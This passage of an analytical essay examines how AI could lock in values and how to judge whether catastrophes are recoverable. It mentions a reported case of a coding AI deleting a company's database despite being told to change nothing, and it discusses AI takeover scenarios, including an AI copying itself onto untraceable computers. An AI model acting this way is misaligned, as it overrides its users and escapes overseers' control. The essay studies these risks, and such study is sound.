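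The government would also store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single fire or earthquake could destroy them all. The copies would develop small errors, but computers can correct these by comparing several copies and keeping whatever most of them contain. If each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

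The same method protects calculations. Several machines do each step, and the most common answer becomes the input to the next. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a billion steps to a billion billion roughly doubles that hardware.

Error correction keeps the stored values intact, but a working AI has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns might change its goals. The government would therefore regularly start up the original AI and have it check the later versions. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, rather than relying on the Supreme Court.

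Suppose the constitution bans cruel punishment, and ten thousand years later a court wants to make a digital prisoner experience a one-year sentence as a thousand years. The original AI has never heard of digital prisoners, so someone has to brief it, and the briefing might influence its answer. The government could run a hundred copies of the AI, give them the facts in different orders, and let them discuss the case. If their answers depended on the order, the government would know the briefing was affecting their judgement. It could then choose a cautious option, such as an ordinary sentence, and keep its other AI systems away from whatever had caused the disagreement.

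### Rulers who never die and citizens who never object

AI could also preserve values by preserving the people who hold them. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into software in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime might never have ended.

Merely living longer would help a dictator much less. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging. Stalin's copies would protect him against many of these, because he would no longer depend on officials who might turn against him.

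Even rulers who die could choose their successors' values. MacAskill expects that most minds created after AGI will be AI systems, and that their makers will choose those systems' preferences. People might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely loved the regime would not need to spy on them.

Values could become fixed in a democracy, too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents could unintentionally end it by giving every new mind the accepted opinions of their own day.

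People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer might alter her brain so that no evidence could make her doubt. Even a reversible change might last. If she made herself want to obey her teacher and want to keep that desire, she would have no reason to remove it later. MacAskill worries that people would feel social pressure to prove their loyalty this way, which would matter most if they then held power for thousands of years.

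### Competition and other limits

All of this depends on someone being able to align AI with a chosen set of values. If nobody can, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems would probably rule the world.

A would-be founder also needs protection from rivals. Assadi lists three conditions under which people might be able to choose their future without competition forcing them to change course: a world government, strong cooperation between powers, or a large advantage for defenders. If none of them holds, he finds it hard to see how people could avoid what he calls an evolutionary future, where competition leads to a world almost nobody would have chosen. If there is a 50 percent chance that no world government forms, a 50 percent chance that cooperation then fails too, and a 50 percent chance that defenders then also lack a large advantage, the chance of such a future is at least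 12.5 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate.

The spread of farming shows that competition can determine how everyone lives. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people would probably not have chosen this.

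Competition might also lock in values. Karnofsky suggests that if digital minds compete for long enough, the most ambitious and aggressive ones might fill the galaxy and do little except gather resources. Their values might be as hard to change as if someone had written them into a constitution.

Settling space could make territory much easier to defend. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that a group holding a star system might be able to keep out even a much stronger attacker, because the distances are enormous and the defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first division of the stars might then last indefinitely. Under a "finders keepers" rule, whoever was most powerful when the first ships left could keep most of the galaxy, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.

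Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that even a dominant institution would face limits. It might meet aliens at least as powerful as itself, though probably not for billions of years. It would eventually run out of usable energy, and some unknown physical event might disrupt the whole universe. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects competition from aliens in about a billion years and concludes that "forever" is the wrong word. On his estimate, bad government could still last about 3,000 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

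### From possible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in would be feasible, not that it will happen. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology. They also think a society lasting trillions of years is more likely than not to be possible, if it doesn't meet aliens. But they acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could not later change.

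One argument that lock-in is likely is that there is so much time for it to happen. Karnofsky points out that a society opposed to lock-in has to keep rejecting it, whereas a few years under a government that wants it might be enough to bring it about. If the chance of lock-in were 1 percent per century, the chance of it happening within ten thousand years would be 63 percent. But strong protections might keep lowering the chance per century, although some of them would themselves have to be very hard to remove.

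Rulers might also reach lock-in gradually, even if they start with no plans beyond the next decade. MacAskill describes leaders who secure ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, the leaders would need to get through 17 of them to pass a million years. With a 5 percent chance of losing power in each period, they would have a 42 percent chance of lasting that long. If that risk halved with each period, their chance would be about 90 percent.

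MacAskill and Assadi think a lock-in is reasonably likely to occur this century, and at least as likely as extinction. This is a judgement that no data could settle in advance. They also define lock-in slightly differently, as civilization entering, or starting to move towards, a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

### History and drifting values

No government or moral code has come close to lasting a million years, which seems to be evidence against lock-in. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but always ends up in one slot. This comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but not that history works the same way. His argument therefore depends on whether AI would remove the causes of change in the table above.

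Hanson doubts that it would. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age, but it too changes and stops working properly. An exact copy of a program written in 1985 may not run on a modern computer. Similarly, a perfect copy of a constitution's first guardian might be of little use in a world it did not understand, and updating it might change its values.

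The institution would have advantages that Hanson's firms and nations lack. A firm, for example, can't bring back its founder unchanged each year to inspect the current managers. But Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's values are too, learning new facts might change them. What the AI means by a word such as "person" could also shift as its understanding of the world changed.

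An institution that feared its values would drift could ban philosophy and, if necessary, stop technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think this would make it quite easy to keep values fixed. Stopping technological progress might also leave the institution unable to escape when the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

### Would everyone come to agree?

If every society reached the same values after enough careful thought, it would matter much less which one took control first. Finnveden and colleagues accept that, in that case, an institution willing to follow philosophical arguments wherever they led might be unable to keep values of its own choosing. Only institutions that refused to consider some arguments could keep their chosen values.

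There is some evidence that people agree about values. People with very different outlooks value health and wealth, and the World Values Survey finds that societies tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression as they grow richer. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that health and wealth help people pursue almost any goal, so people can agree on them while ultimately wanting different things. They compare moral reflection to two people setting out from the same spot, who are still close together after ten metres whichever way they went, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. The shift towards liberal values might also have happened because those values suit economies that need human workers, in which case it might stop once AI does the work.

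Agreement depends partly on whether there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. If there are, careful thinkers might all discover them, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the truth would seem so strange that many people would avoid learning it or not want to act on it. If there are no such facts, people who start from different intuitions have no obvious reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who cared only about creating as much pleasure as possible would need to agree on which experiences were best, including some that no human has had.

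Whether long reflection would lead everyone to the same values is likely to remain disputed, because nobody has observed people reflecting for a thousand years with superhuman advisers. Even if people would eventually agree, a government that fixed its values first might never reach that agreement.

### Rulers who could change course but never do

Imagine nine immortal rulers who meet every week and can repeal any law by majority vote. At any of their 52 million meetings over a million years, they could vote to give someone else a say, but they never do.

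The nine rulers could change this system, but MacAskill still regards cases like it as central to what people worry about when they talk of lock-in. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave. An effect is path-dependent if it could easily not have happened, and persistent if it can be expected to last for a meaningful part of civilization's future. MacAskill also requires that it predictably change how valuable that future is. The nine's rule meets all these conditions if, for example, they came to power by narrowly winning a war and govern badly, even though they could repeal the law.

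Such rulers might never use that ability, because they benefit from the system and can choose advisers who share their outlook. MacAskill notes that a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument or defend his views to anyone.

For everyone they rule, the result is the same as if the law could not be repealed. But persuading five of the nine would be enough to end their rule, whereas no argument would stop an AI that two countries had built to enforce a treaty regardless of what they later said. Anyone who calls a political system irreversible should therefore say who cannot reverse it, and whether those who can are likely to try.

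### When lock-in is a loss

Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default but can imagine good cases, such as permanent protection for human rights. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every change except those made through processes people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Citizens could then change almost any law, but nobody could abolish elections.

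Some lock-in may be necessary to prevent worse kinds. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox in a passage from *What We Owe The Future* that Hanson quotes. If nothing is locked in, the most ruthless group may eventually defeat the others and lock in everything. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to prevent this could impose its own values on everyone. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. His objection is serious, because an army strong enough to stop every coup could also keep a government in office after it cancelled elections.

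Whether a lock-in is a catastrophe depends on how good the fixed future would be compared with the futures it rules out. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth only 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. Suppose the best achievable future has a value of 100, and someone can lock in a future worth 20. On MacAskill's estimate, this would at least double the expected value of the future. But it could also be an existential catastrophe, because it would rule out every future worth more than 20 and so destroy most of humanity's potential.

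Much of the usual advice is to put off binding decisions until people know more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that waiting can also do harm, because some deals are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out. Two countries with equal chances of winning a race to build advanced AI might both prefer a guaranteed half of the gains to an all-or-nothing gamble. Once one was clearly ahead, it would have no selfish reason to agree to an even split.

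Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* recommends safeguards for such deals. The parties would have to show that they understood the terms, and a deal could be cancelled if it was clearly misconceived when they made it. A cap would also limit the share of future resources that they could stake. With a cap of 10 percent, even a disastrous deal that nobody could cancel would leave the other 90 percent uncommitted.

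## Recoverability as a property of the event

On the event view, features of the catastrophe itself, such as how many people it kills, determine whether anyone can recover from it. Someone who has to write safety rules for AI might want a test this simple, because deciding whether a catastrophe would be permanent can otherwise require evidence about coal seams, robot hands and the stability of a constitution over millions of years.

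In its strongest form, the view is that some events are unrecoverable by their nature. For example, if a fire destroys the only copy of a book, nothing the owner does afterwards will bring back the text. Ord, quoted by Kasirzadeh, similarly writes that an existential catastrophe must "by its very nature" be "the decisive moment of human history". If such events exist, a regulator could list them, or set a level of severity above which every event counts as unrecoverable.

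Such a test would be easy to use. Inspectors with the same casualty estimates would reach the same answer and could check each other's work, without having to predict what the survivors' descendants will be doing in five hundred years. The test would also be hard to abuse, because its result wouldn't depend on whether survivors would rebuild. An AI company would have a financial reason to be optimistic about that, and nobody could prove it wrong.

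### Lists and severity thresholds

Bostrom proposed an early threshold when he classified risks by scope and intensity. Torres explains in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015) that existential risks in this scheme are "terminal" in intensity and "transgenerational" in scope, meaning they affect every generation that could ever exist. Judging whether a risk is transgenerational requires a forecast, since a death toll does not show what will happen to later generations.

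OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three areas of AI capability that the company tracks, one of which is biology and chemistry. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, so a harm that people could later repair can still qualify if it happens fast enough. These criteria make sense for choosing which dangers to prepare for in advance, but they do not produce a list of unrecoverable events.

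A list also depends on how its entries are defined. Many people would include "loss of control", and California already requires AI developers to report such incidents. But *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that official definitions differ on whether control can return. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This arguably covers a real case where a coding system wiped a company's database after its user told it to change nothing. A list using this definition would put a lost database in the same category as the end of human rule.

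Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these on a graph of severity against persistence and divided it into three regions. "Deviation" covers damage below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control is worse but can be contained, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

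Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and permanence, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of their graph. They argue that longer disasters generally cost more, and that the two measures nearly coincide for their 12 scenarios. But the graph cannot represent a terrible disaster that ends soon, or a permanent one that is painless. They also left human disempowerment out of the study because it was too uncertain.

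Stix and colleagues use a logarithmic scale that puts $1 at 0 and $550 trillion, their cost for extinction, at 100. If damage were proportional to deaths, a disaster that killed three quarters of humanity would score about 99. Parfit's two wars, one killing 99 percent of people and the other killing everyone, would score 99.97 and 100. Stix and colleagues say they found no numerical threshold for existential catastrophe in the literature and set their own only as an illustration.

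Their study also uses "persistence" in a narrower sense than permanence, to mean how hard it is to stop a disaster from doing further harm. They compare stopping it to interrupting a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. A virus that died out within a year would therefore have low persistence even if the survivors never rebuilt anything.

### Two disasters with the same death toll

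Two hypothetical disasters each kill four billion people within a year. The first is a virus that kills half the people in every country and occupation, so half the surgeons and electrical engineers survive. The libraries and power stations are undamaged, and most parliaments can still meet. The second is a war in which AI-guided weapons destroy the large cities and their universities, archives, factories and government offices. Most survivors lived far from any of these, and few know how to run a power station or a ministry.

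A threshold based on deaths would put the two disasters in the same category. Sienicki and Sienicki would instead ask whether enough of civilization's capacity survives or can be restored, and whether people still have meaningful influence or could regain it. The first disaster probably passes both tests, but the second might fail both.

A defender of the event view can reply that what an event destroys is as much a feature of it as how many people it kills, so the regulator could count ruined power stations and dead engineers as well as total deaths. This would separate the two disasters, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give a power station relative to a university, and that takes a theory of how societies rebuild. The inspectors could apply the resulting rule without forecasting recovery themselves, because whoever wrote the rule would already have made that forecast.

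Adding more features of the event does not help if the same event can be recoverable in one world and unrecoverable in another. The virus could strike when two billion people can farm by hand, or a century later, when machines do all the farming and nobody remembers how to farm. It could kill the same number of people and damage the same buildings both times. Any difference in the chances of recovery would come from the society it struck, which even a complete description of the event would leave out.

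### Enormous harm that ends

Greaves's imaginary case "Short-lived astronomical suffering" separates severity from permanence even more sharply. In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates more people than the total expected to live after 2200, and all of them live in constant torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that without the sadist, humanity would enjoy 10 units of well-being per century for ten centuries from 2000, and that the victims' suffering subtracts 90 units. Counting from 2000, the total falls from 100 to 10, nearly as great a loss as if humanity had died out in 2000. Counting from 2200, the total is 80 with or without the sadist.

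The case also shows that "permanent loss" has two meanings. In 2500, history since 2000 will still have gone 90 units worse than it might have. In this first sense every past harm is permanent, even a broken arm that healed long ago. In the second sense, a loss is permanent only if, at every later date, a large part of the value that would otherwise still be to come is missing. The sadist's crime is not permanent in the second sense, which is the one Greaves needs when she suggests adding permanence to the definition of existential catastrophe.

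She admits that the case is unrealistic and excludes it to keep attention on the dangers people actually worry about, all of which involve lasting harm. A horror as bad as extinction arguably deserves as much effort to prevent, which is a reason to take severity seriously in its own right. But severity does not make a harm unrecoverable, so a severity threshold would misclassify this case.

### What belongs to the event

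If recoverability is a property of the event, it depends on what counts as part of the event. Greaves considers a strict "intrinsicality requirement", under which only what belongs to an event itself can make it a catastrophe. The 2004 Boxing Day tsunami counts as a catastrophe under this requirement because the deaths it caused are part of what people mean by "the tsunami".

The intrinsicality requirement separates an existential catastrophe from the events that cause it. In one example, a man helps a stranger across a road. The short delay changes when she later conceives a child, so a different child is born, and through a long chain of such accidents a dictator takes permanent control of the world a century later. Helping the stranger would be an existential catastrophe if the term covered any event that brings about the loss of most of the future's value, but under the requirement it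 is only a cause of one.

Greaves finds it a little strange to call the man's good deed a catastrophe, but thinks that doing so need not cause any problems. Refusing to help was just as likely to set off a disaster, so he had no reason to act differently.

A much worse consequence of the requirement itself is that it excludes the standard examples of existential catastrophe. If everyone died tomorrow, the event would contain about eight billion deaths. On Bostrom's estimate of at least 10<sup>16</sup> possible future lives, those deaths are less than a millionth of the lives lost. An AI takeover might contain no deaths at all. Both are existential almost entirely because of what happens in the centuries afterwards. Greaves is not sure that the requirement works even for ordinary disasters, since people might fairly count children's missed schooling as part of the harm of COVID-19.

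Defenders of the event view can accept that most of the loss comes later and still hold that features of the event guarantee it. This is convincing for extinction, because the event includes the death of the last human, and no human will live after it unless someone or something recreates the species. It is much less convincing for a takeover. If an AI gains control of every army, the events of that day may not show whether it will keep control for ten years or forever.

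Greaves also considers counting only those later losses that follow fairly predictably from the event. That would exclude the kindness of the man at the roadside, which led to the dictatorship by pure accident. But this version requires predicting the losses, and much of the event view's appeal was that it avoided predictions. She thinks that once predictions are needed, it is more natural to define existential catastrophe by its effect on the expected value of the future.

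### Knowing only afterwards

An existential catastrophe can be defined after the fact, as an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Whether an event qualifies then depends on what actually happens, not on anyone's opinion, so one can wait for the outcome instead of predicting it.

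If recoverability is a property of the event, nobody can know at the time whether a catastrophe is unrecoverable. The dictatorship that only looks permanent is one example. Waiting may not settle the question, because even after a thousand years the regime could still fall in the next century, with most of humanity's future still to come.

People could still act on this definition, since existential risk concerns what might happen. If there is a 10 percent chance of a worldwide AI-backed dictatorship, and a 90 percent chance that it would be permanent and destroy most of the future's value, the existential risk from this source is 9 percent. Preventing the takeover would remove that risk, even though nobody could ever confirm that the dictatorship would have lasted. But the inspectors would again have to estimate probabilities, and they could not settle a disagreement by examining the event.

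Greaves uses another imaginary case, "Secret lock-in", to distinguish a catastrophe from people's learning of it. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. They organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows.

Suppose a defector publishes the proof forty years later. Most people's estimate of their chance of freedom might fall overnight from 60 percent to almost nothing, but their real prospects would be no worse than the day before. Greaves's intuition, which seems right, is that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and the discovery is only evidence of it. She adds that someone who called the discovery a catastrophe too would not necessarily waste effort trying to prevent it. People can hardly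 make themselves less likely to learn that the regime is permanent without also making themselves less likely to learn that it isn't.

This case supports part of the event view. Whether a loss is permanent depends on what has happened in the world, and a hopeful population can be wrong about it forever. But it also counts against using a list or threshold to identify such losses, because to everyone outside the inner circle, the takeover looks exactly like one the resistance could reverse.

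### The point of no return

People might also fail to notice when an outcome becomes unavoidable because nothing dramatic happens at the time. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, agrees with Ord that the date that matters is the point of no return. For Kokotajlo, this is the day when people working to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gives three examples in which it comes before any AI is in political control:

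- A developer is keeping a superhuman AI isolated because nobody knows how to align it. Rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weaker AI systems are spread through the economy. They improve faster than safety research does, and they make so much money that politicians will not slow them down or keep them out of powerful positions.
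- AI is not yet good at much except persuasion, but propaganda has damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously.

None of these cases would show up in a count of deaths. Charbel-Raphaël (2024), in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?*, adds that people might be happy at this stage, without realising they were doomed. A smaller disaster that frightened governments into acting would help only if it came before the point of no return. Kulveit and colleagues quote a related point from Bostrom (2002), that even a very slow decline can matter for policy today because choices made soon may decide whether civilization starts down a track that leads inevitably to that decline.

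In some physical systems the order is reversed, and visible failure comes before the point of no return. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016), a mathematical study of systems that tip suddenly from one state to another, shows how to calculate when a system begins to fail and the later time when nothing can save it. In its biological example, a crashing population can still be saved until all of it has died.

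Climate scientists have more trouble finding the date when a loss becomes unrecoverable. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) distinguishes a tipping level from a point of no return. A tipping level is an amount of pressure on the climate that will cause a result such as the loss of an ice sheet if it lasts long enough. After the point of no return, the result follows even if the pressure eases. Because oceans and ice respond slowly, people can exceed the tipping level for a while and still avoid the result. The study recommends staying below the tipping level, which is easier to estimate because the Earth's past climates provide evidence about it, whereas there are no past AI takeovers to provide similar evidence.

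A more basic objection is that a point of no return exists only relative to what someone can do. If a car is heading for a cliff at 30 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 56 metres to stop, so the point of no return is 56 metres from the edge. With brakes half as strong, it is about 113 metres from the edge. Similarly, the last date for preventing a takeover depends on whether a few researchers, one government or all governments together would be acting to prevent it. Kokotajlo defines his date relative to a particular group and its current influence, so a different group would have a different date.

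Influence may also decline gradually, which makes any single date for the point of no return somewhat arbitrary. Suppose that in 2030 the best possible effort would have a 50 percent chance of preventing a takeover, and that this chance falls by a fifth every year. It drops below 25 percent in 2034, below 10 percent in 2038 and below 1 percent in 2048, and one could defend any of these years as the point of no return. The chance falls most in the first year, by ten percentage points, so people who treated 2038 as their deadline might waste the years in which they could have achieved the most. Kokotajlo accepts that control might fade over several years, and that the process may already have begun.

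Lost influence might also return. *AI timelines and points of no return* describes a "soft" point of no return, when people could in theory still turn off powerful AI systems but no longer have the political will. One reader objected that political will comes and goes. If AI caused mass unemployment, for example, voters might elect opponents of AI. The author replied that the term applies only once everything is so captive that no independent will to govern remains. This makes the definition consistent but hard to apply, because it may be difficult to tell whether a public has given up permanently or only temporarily.

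A single date is most useful when influence would disappear almost at once, as it would if an AI copied itself onto thousands of computers that nobody can trace. If influence would decline over decades, it is better to estimate how much would be lost with each year of delay.

### Where the event view works best

Treating recoverability as a property of the event works best for human extinction. If everyone is dead, it follows without any forecast that humans will not recover by their own efforts, although what might replace them still depends on what is left. A slightly lower threshold is also defensible. Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, which means a death toll between 99.999 and 99.9999 percent. But that threshold depends on her forecast of how small groups would fare.

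After a collapse, the death toll is a poor guide to whether civilization can recover, and a fuller list of the damage is useful mainly as evidence for forecasting whether people will rebuild. Lock-in is sometimes easier to judge from the event itself. If two countries publicly switch on automated armies to enforce a treaty, experts can inspect the mechanism and record the date. They could not do this if the mechanism were secret, or if the rulers could give up power but never chose to.

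The view works worst for permanent disempowerment, because a gradual loss of influence might include no event that a regulator could put on a list. A sudden seizure of power by AI would be such an event, but its permanence would still be in doubt.

Lists and thresholds could still serve as alarms. A regulator might treat any disaster above a certain death toll as unrecoverable until someone gives good evidence that it isn't. This rule would be easy to administer and would err on the side of caution for pandemics and wars. But it would miss an unrecoverable handover of decisions to AI, because no one would die during the process.

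## Recoverability as a property of the surviving civilization

On the capacity view, recoverability is the chance that the surviving civilization regains what it lost. That chance depends on what the survivors have left to rebuild with, so the same virus could be recoverable for a society that can still farm by hand and unrecoverable for one that cannot.

Those things include people, books and machines, but also the ability to organise them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society can lose this ability while keeping its equipment and expertise. A country might come through a war with spare transformers in its warehouses and most of its engineers alive, but still fail to restore its power grid because the telephones don't work and two rival governments are giving the engineers contradictory orders.

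### A formula for existential risk

Sienicki and Sienicki turn the view into a formula. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Let E be an existential outcome, meaning that at least one of three things happens: humans die out, they permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilization, or they permanently lose meaningful influence over its direction. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

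P(C) is the chance of the catastrophe. Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent losses if the catastrophe happens, so 1 − Q is the chance that it suffers at least one. P(E without C) is the chance that a permanent loss happens without the catastrophe, as in the handover. With invented values of 10 percent for P(C), 80 percent for Q and 3 percent for P(E without C), the existential risk is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.03, or 5 percent.

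In this example, ignoring P(E without C) would leave out three fifths of the risk. It would also make precautions such as seed banks and underground shelters look more useful than they are, since they don't help people who are healthy and well fed but powerless.

The formula follows from the rules of probability and does not show what causes a permanent loss. Suppose a pandemic strikes in 2040, people fully recover by 2060, and an unrelated AI takeover succeeds in 2070. This history contains both a catastrophe and a permanent loss, so it counts towards P(C) × (1 − Q), although the pandemic did no permanent harm. Measuring the damage a catastrophe does to humanity's prospects also requires estimating what those prospects would have been without it.

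### Why the separate chances cannot be multiplied

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against calculating Q by multiplying separate estimates of the chances of avoiding extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment, because these outcomes can overlap and share causes.

In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely aftermaths of the same catastrophe, humans die out in 10, permanently lose civilization in 20, and permanently lose their influence in 30. The chances of avoiding these losses are 90, 80 and 70 percent, which multiply to about 50 percent. That figure is too low because multiplying treats the losses as independent. Extinct humans have no civilization or influence, so the 10 extinctions are also among the 20 and the 30. Between 30 and 40 of the aftermaths therefore include at least one permanent loss, and Q, the chance of avoiding all three, is between 60 and 70 percent.

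Estimates for different disasters or periods cannot be combined. For example, the chance that humans survive the first fifty years after a pandemic cannot be combined with the chance that they ever rebuild after a nuclear war.

### "Unrecoverable" as a matter of degree

Q can take any value from 0 to 1, so it is unclear where "unrecoverable" begins. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022) argues that there is little reason to draw a line at all. Arepo writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly for longtermists, who give great weight to how present actions affect the far future.

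Suppose someone calls a disaster unrecoverable when the chance of recovery is below 5 percent. Disasters with a 4 percent and a 6 percent chance of recovery then get different labels, though they are almost equally bad, while disasters with a 6 percent and a 95 percent chance get the same one. Anyone deciding which disaster to work on would still need the probabilities of recovery, along with estimates of how likely each disaster is and how easily people could prevent it.

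The line also causes problems when applied to the present. Nobody knows how likely humanity is to have a good long-term future, even if no catastrophe strikes soon. A pessimist might put the chance at 3 percent, and would then have to say that the world is already unrecoverable. Arepo adds that it is hard to imagine a real dictatorship or resource shortage that seemed so permanent that someone maximising expected value would give up. This point is convincing only to people who think the possible future is valuable enough to justify pursuing tiny chances of reaching it.

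Arepo also objects that people who study recovery aim at the wrong target. Some use "recovery" to mean regaining industry, others today's technology, and others a space programme that could settle other planets. Arepo thinks that whether survivors could reinvent the iPhone matters much less than whether their civilization would eventually reach the stars. Survivors might return to today's level of technology but find it harder than we would to advance further. They might also collapse again, perhaps many times.

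Measuring recovery by whether people settle other stars is controversial because it assumes that more lives make the future better. Arepo raises the same objection to the usual definition of existential catastrophe, arguing that it covers a civilization that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies. But the argument also works with a more modest aim, because someone who only wants humanity to live well on Earth for another million years should still care whether a rebuilt civilization would soon destroy itself.

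### The case for keeping a category

Sienicki and Sienicki's strict usage treats irreversibility as all-or-nothing, just as a patient is either dead or alive whatever a doctor estimates the chance of survival to be. The 4 and 6 percent in Arepo's problem therefore describe only how uncertain people are about whether civilization will come back. This seems to be the best reply to Arepo, because it reconciles all-or-nothing permanence with forecasts that vary by degree.

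The reply justifies keeping the category for describing outcomes, but it is less useful to people making decisions. Before the outcome, they have only the forecast, and applying a threshold would discard most of the information in it.

Labelling a catastrophe recoverable or unrecoverable could still be useful if the chances of recovery were either very high or very low. Survivors with good land and no enemy might nearly always rebuild, while survivors facing a hostile, self-sufficient AI might almost never do so. If the two situations were equally likely, with chances of 90 percent and zero, the average would be 45 percent, which describes neither situation. A more informative summary would be that the disaster is probably recoverable unless such an AI is still running.

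In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that influencing which values and institutions become locked in could greatly improve the long-term future, even without reducing existential risk. If they are right, two civilizations that both recovered from a disaster could still have futures of very different value. *Against Maxipok* rejects the view that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best achievable, which it says underlies "maxipok", Bostrom's principle of making the reduction of existential risk the overriding priority. That view would also support a sharp line between recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes, because all that would matter about a disaster is which of the two groups of futures it left humanity in.

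### A model of repeated collapse

A small model with invented figures shows what changes when the target is lasting security instead of today's technology. Lasting security means that the risk of extinction or another collapse has become negligible. An industrial period is a time when a civilization is advanced enough to destroy itself. In the model, each industrial period ends in lasting security with probability 0.4, in collapse with probability 0.5, or in extinction with probability 0.1. The survivors rebuild and begin another industrial period after 90 percent of collapses, and never do after the other 10 percent.

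Let V be the chance, at the start of an industrial period, that civilization eventually reaches security. It can get there directly, or it can collapse, rebuild and try again with the same chance as before:

V = 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.9 × V), so V = 0.4 / (1 − 0.45) = 72.7 percent.

Just after a collapse, the survivors first have to rebuild, so their chance of security is 0.9 × 72.7, or 65.5 percent. The collapse therefore lowers civilization's earlier chance of security by a tenth. Extinction would reduce that chance to zero, so by this measure the collapse is a tenth as bad as extinction.

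The loss equals the chance of never rebuilding because, in this version of the model, a rebuilt civilization has exactly the same prospects as the first one, so regaining today's technology restores everything. Arepo's complaint about the wrong target applies only if later industrial periods differ from the first.

Suppose later periods are riskier, with a 0.3 chance of security, 0.5 of collapse and 0.2 of extinction. A civilization starting one of these periods has a 0.3 / (1 − 0.45), or 54.5 percent, chance of eventually reaching security. The present civilization's chance is 0.4 + 0.45 × 54.5 percent, or 64.5 percent. Just after a collapse, it falls to 0.9 × 54.5 percent, or 49.1 percent, a relative loss of 24 percent. Even if survivors were certain to rebuild, the loss would be about 15 percent.

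Measured by industry alone, the chance of recovery is 90 percent in both versions. Measured by lasting security, it is 65.5 percent in the first and 49.1 percent in the second. But not all of the remaining risk comes from the collapse. In the first version, civilization already had a 27.3 percent chance of never reaching security before the collapse, which raised that chance to 34.5 percent. Using the whole 34.5 percent as 1 − Q would attribute risk to the collapse that existed before it.

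The model also implies that small setbacks reduce humanity's long-term prospects, as Arepo says of the 2008 financial crisis. Suppose a crisis delays lasting security by two years, and each year carries a 0.2 percent chance of collapse. If a collapse would reduce humanity's prospects by 24 percent, the delay reduces them by about 0.1 percent, and there is no obvious boundary between this loss and larger ones.

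### Would a second attempt be harder?

Arepo's later essay, *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, argues that later attempts at civilization would be harder because each one uses up the easiest resources to reach. It compares civilization to people who live on the apples of one very tall tree. They eat the lowest apples first and build longer ladders to reach the rest. If they lose their ladders and have to start again with short ones, the apples they could reach are already gone.

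One reader objected that this shows only why rebuilding would be hard, because people who had rebuilt their tall ladders would be fine. Arepo accepted the criticism of the parable. The essay also has a second argument, which is that scarce resources would slow progress and so keep a rebuilt civilization in its dangerous period for longer. If the yearly risk of collapse is *r* and the period lasts *N* years, the chance of getting through it is

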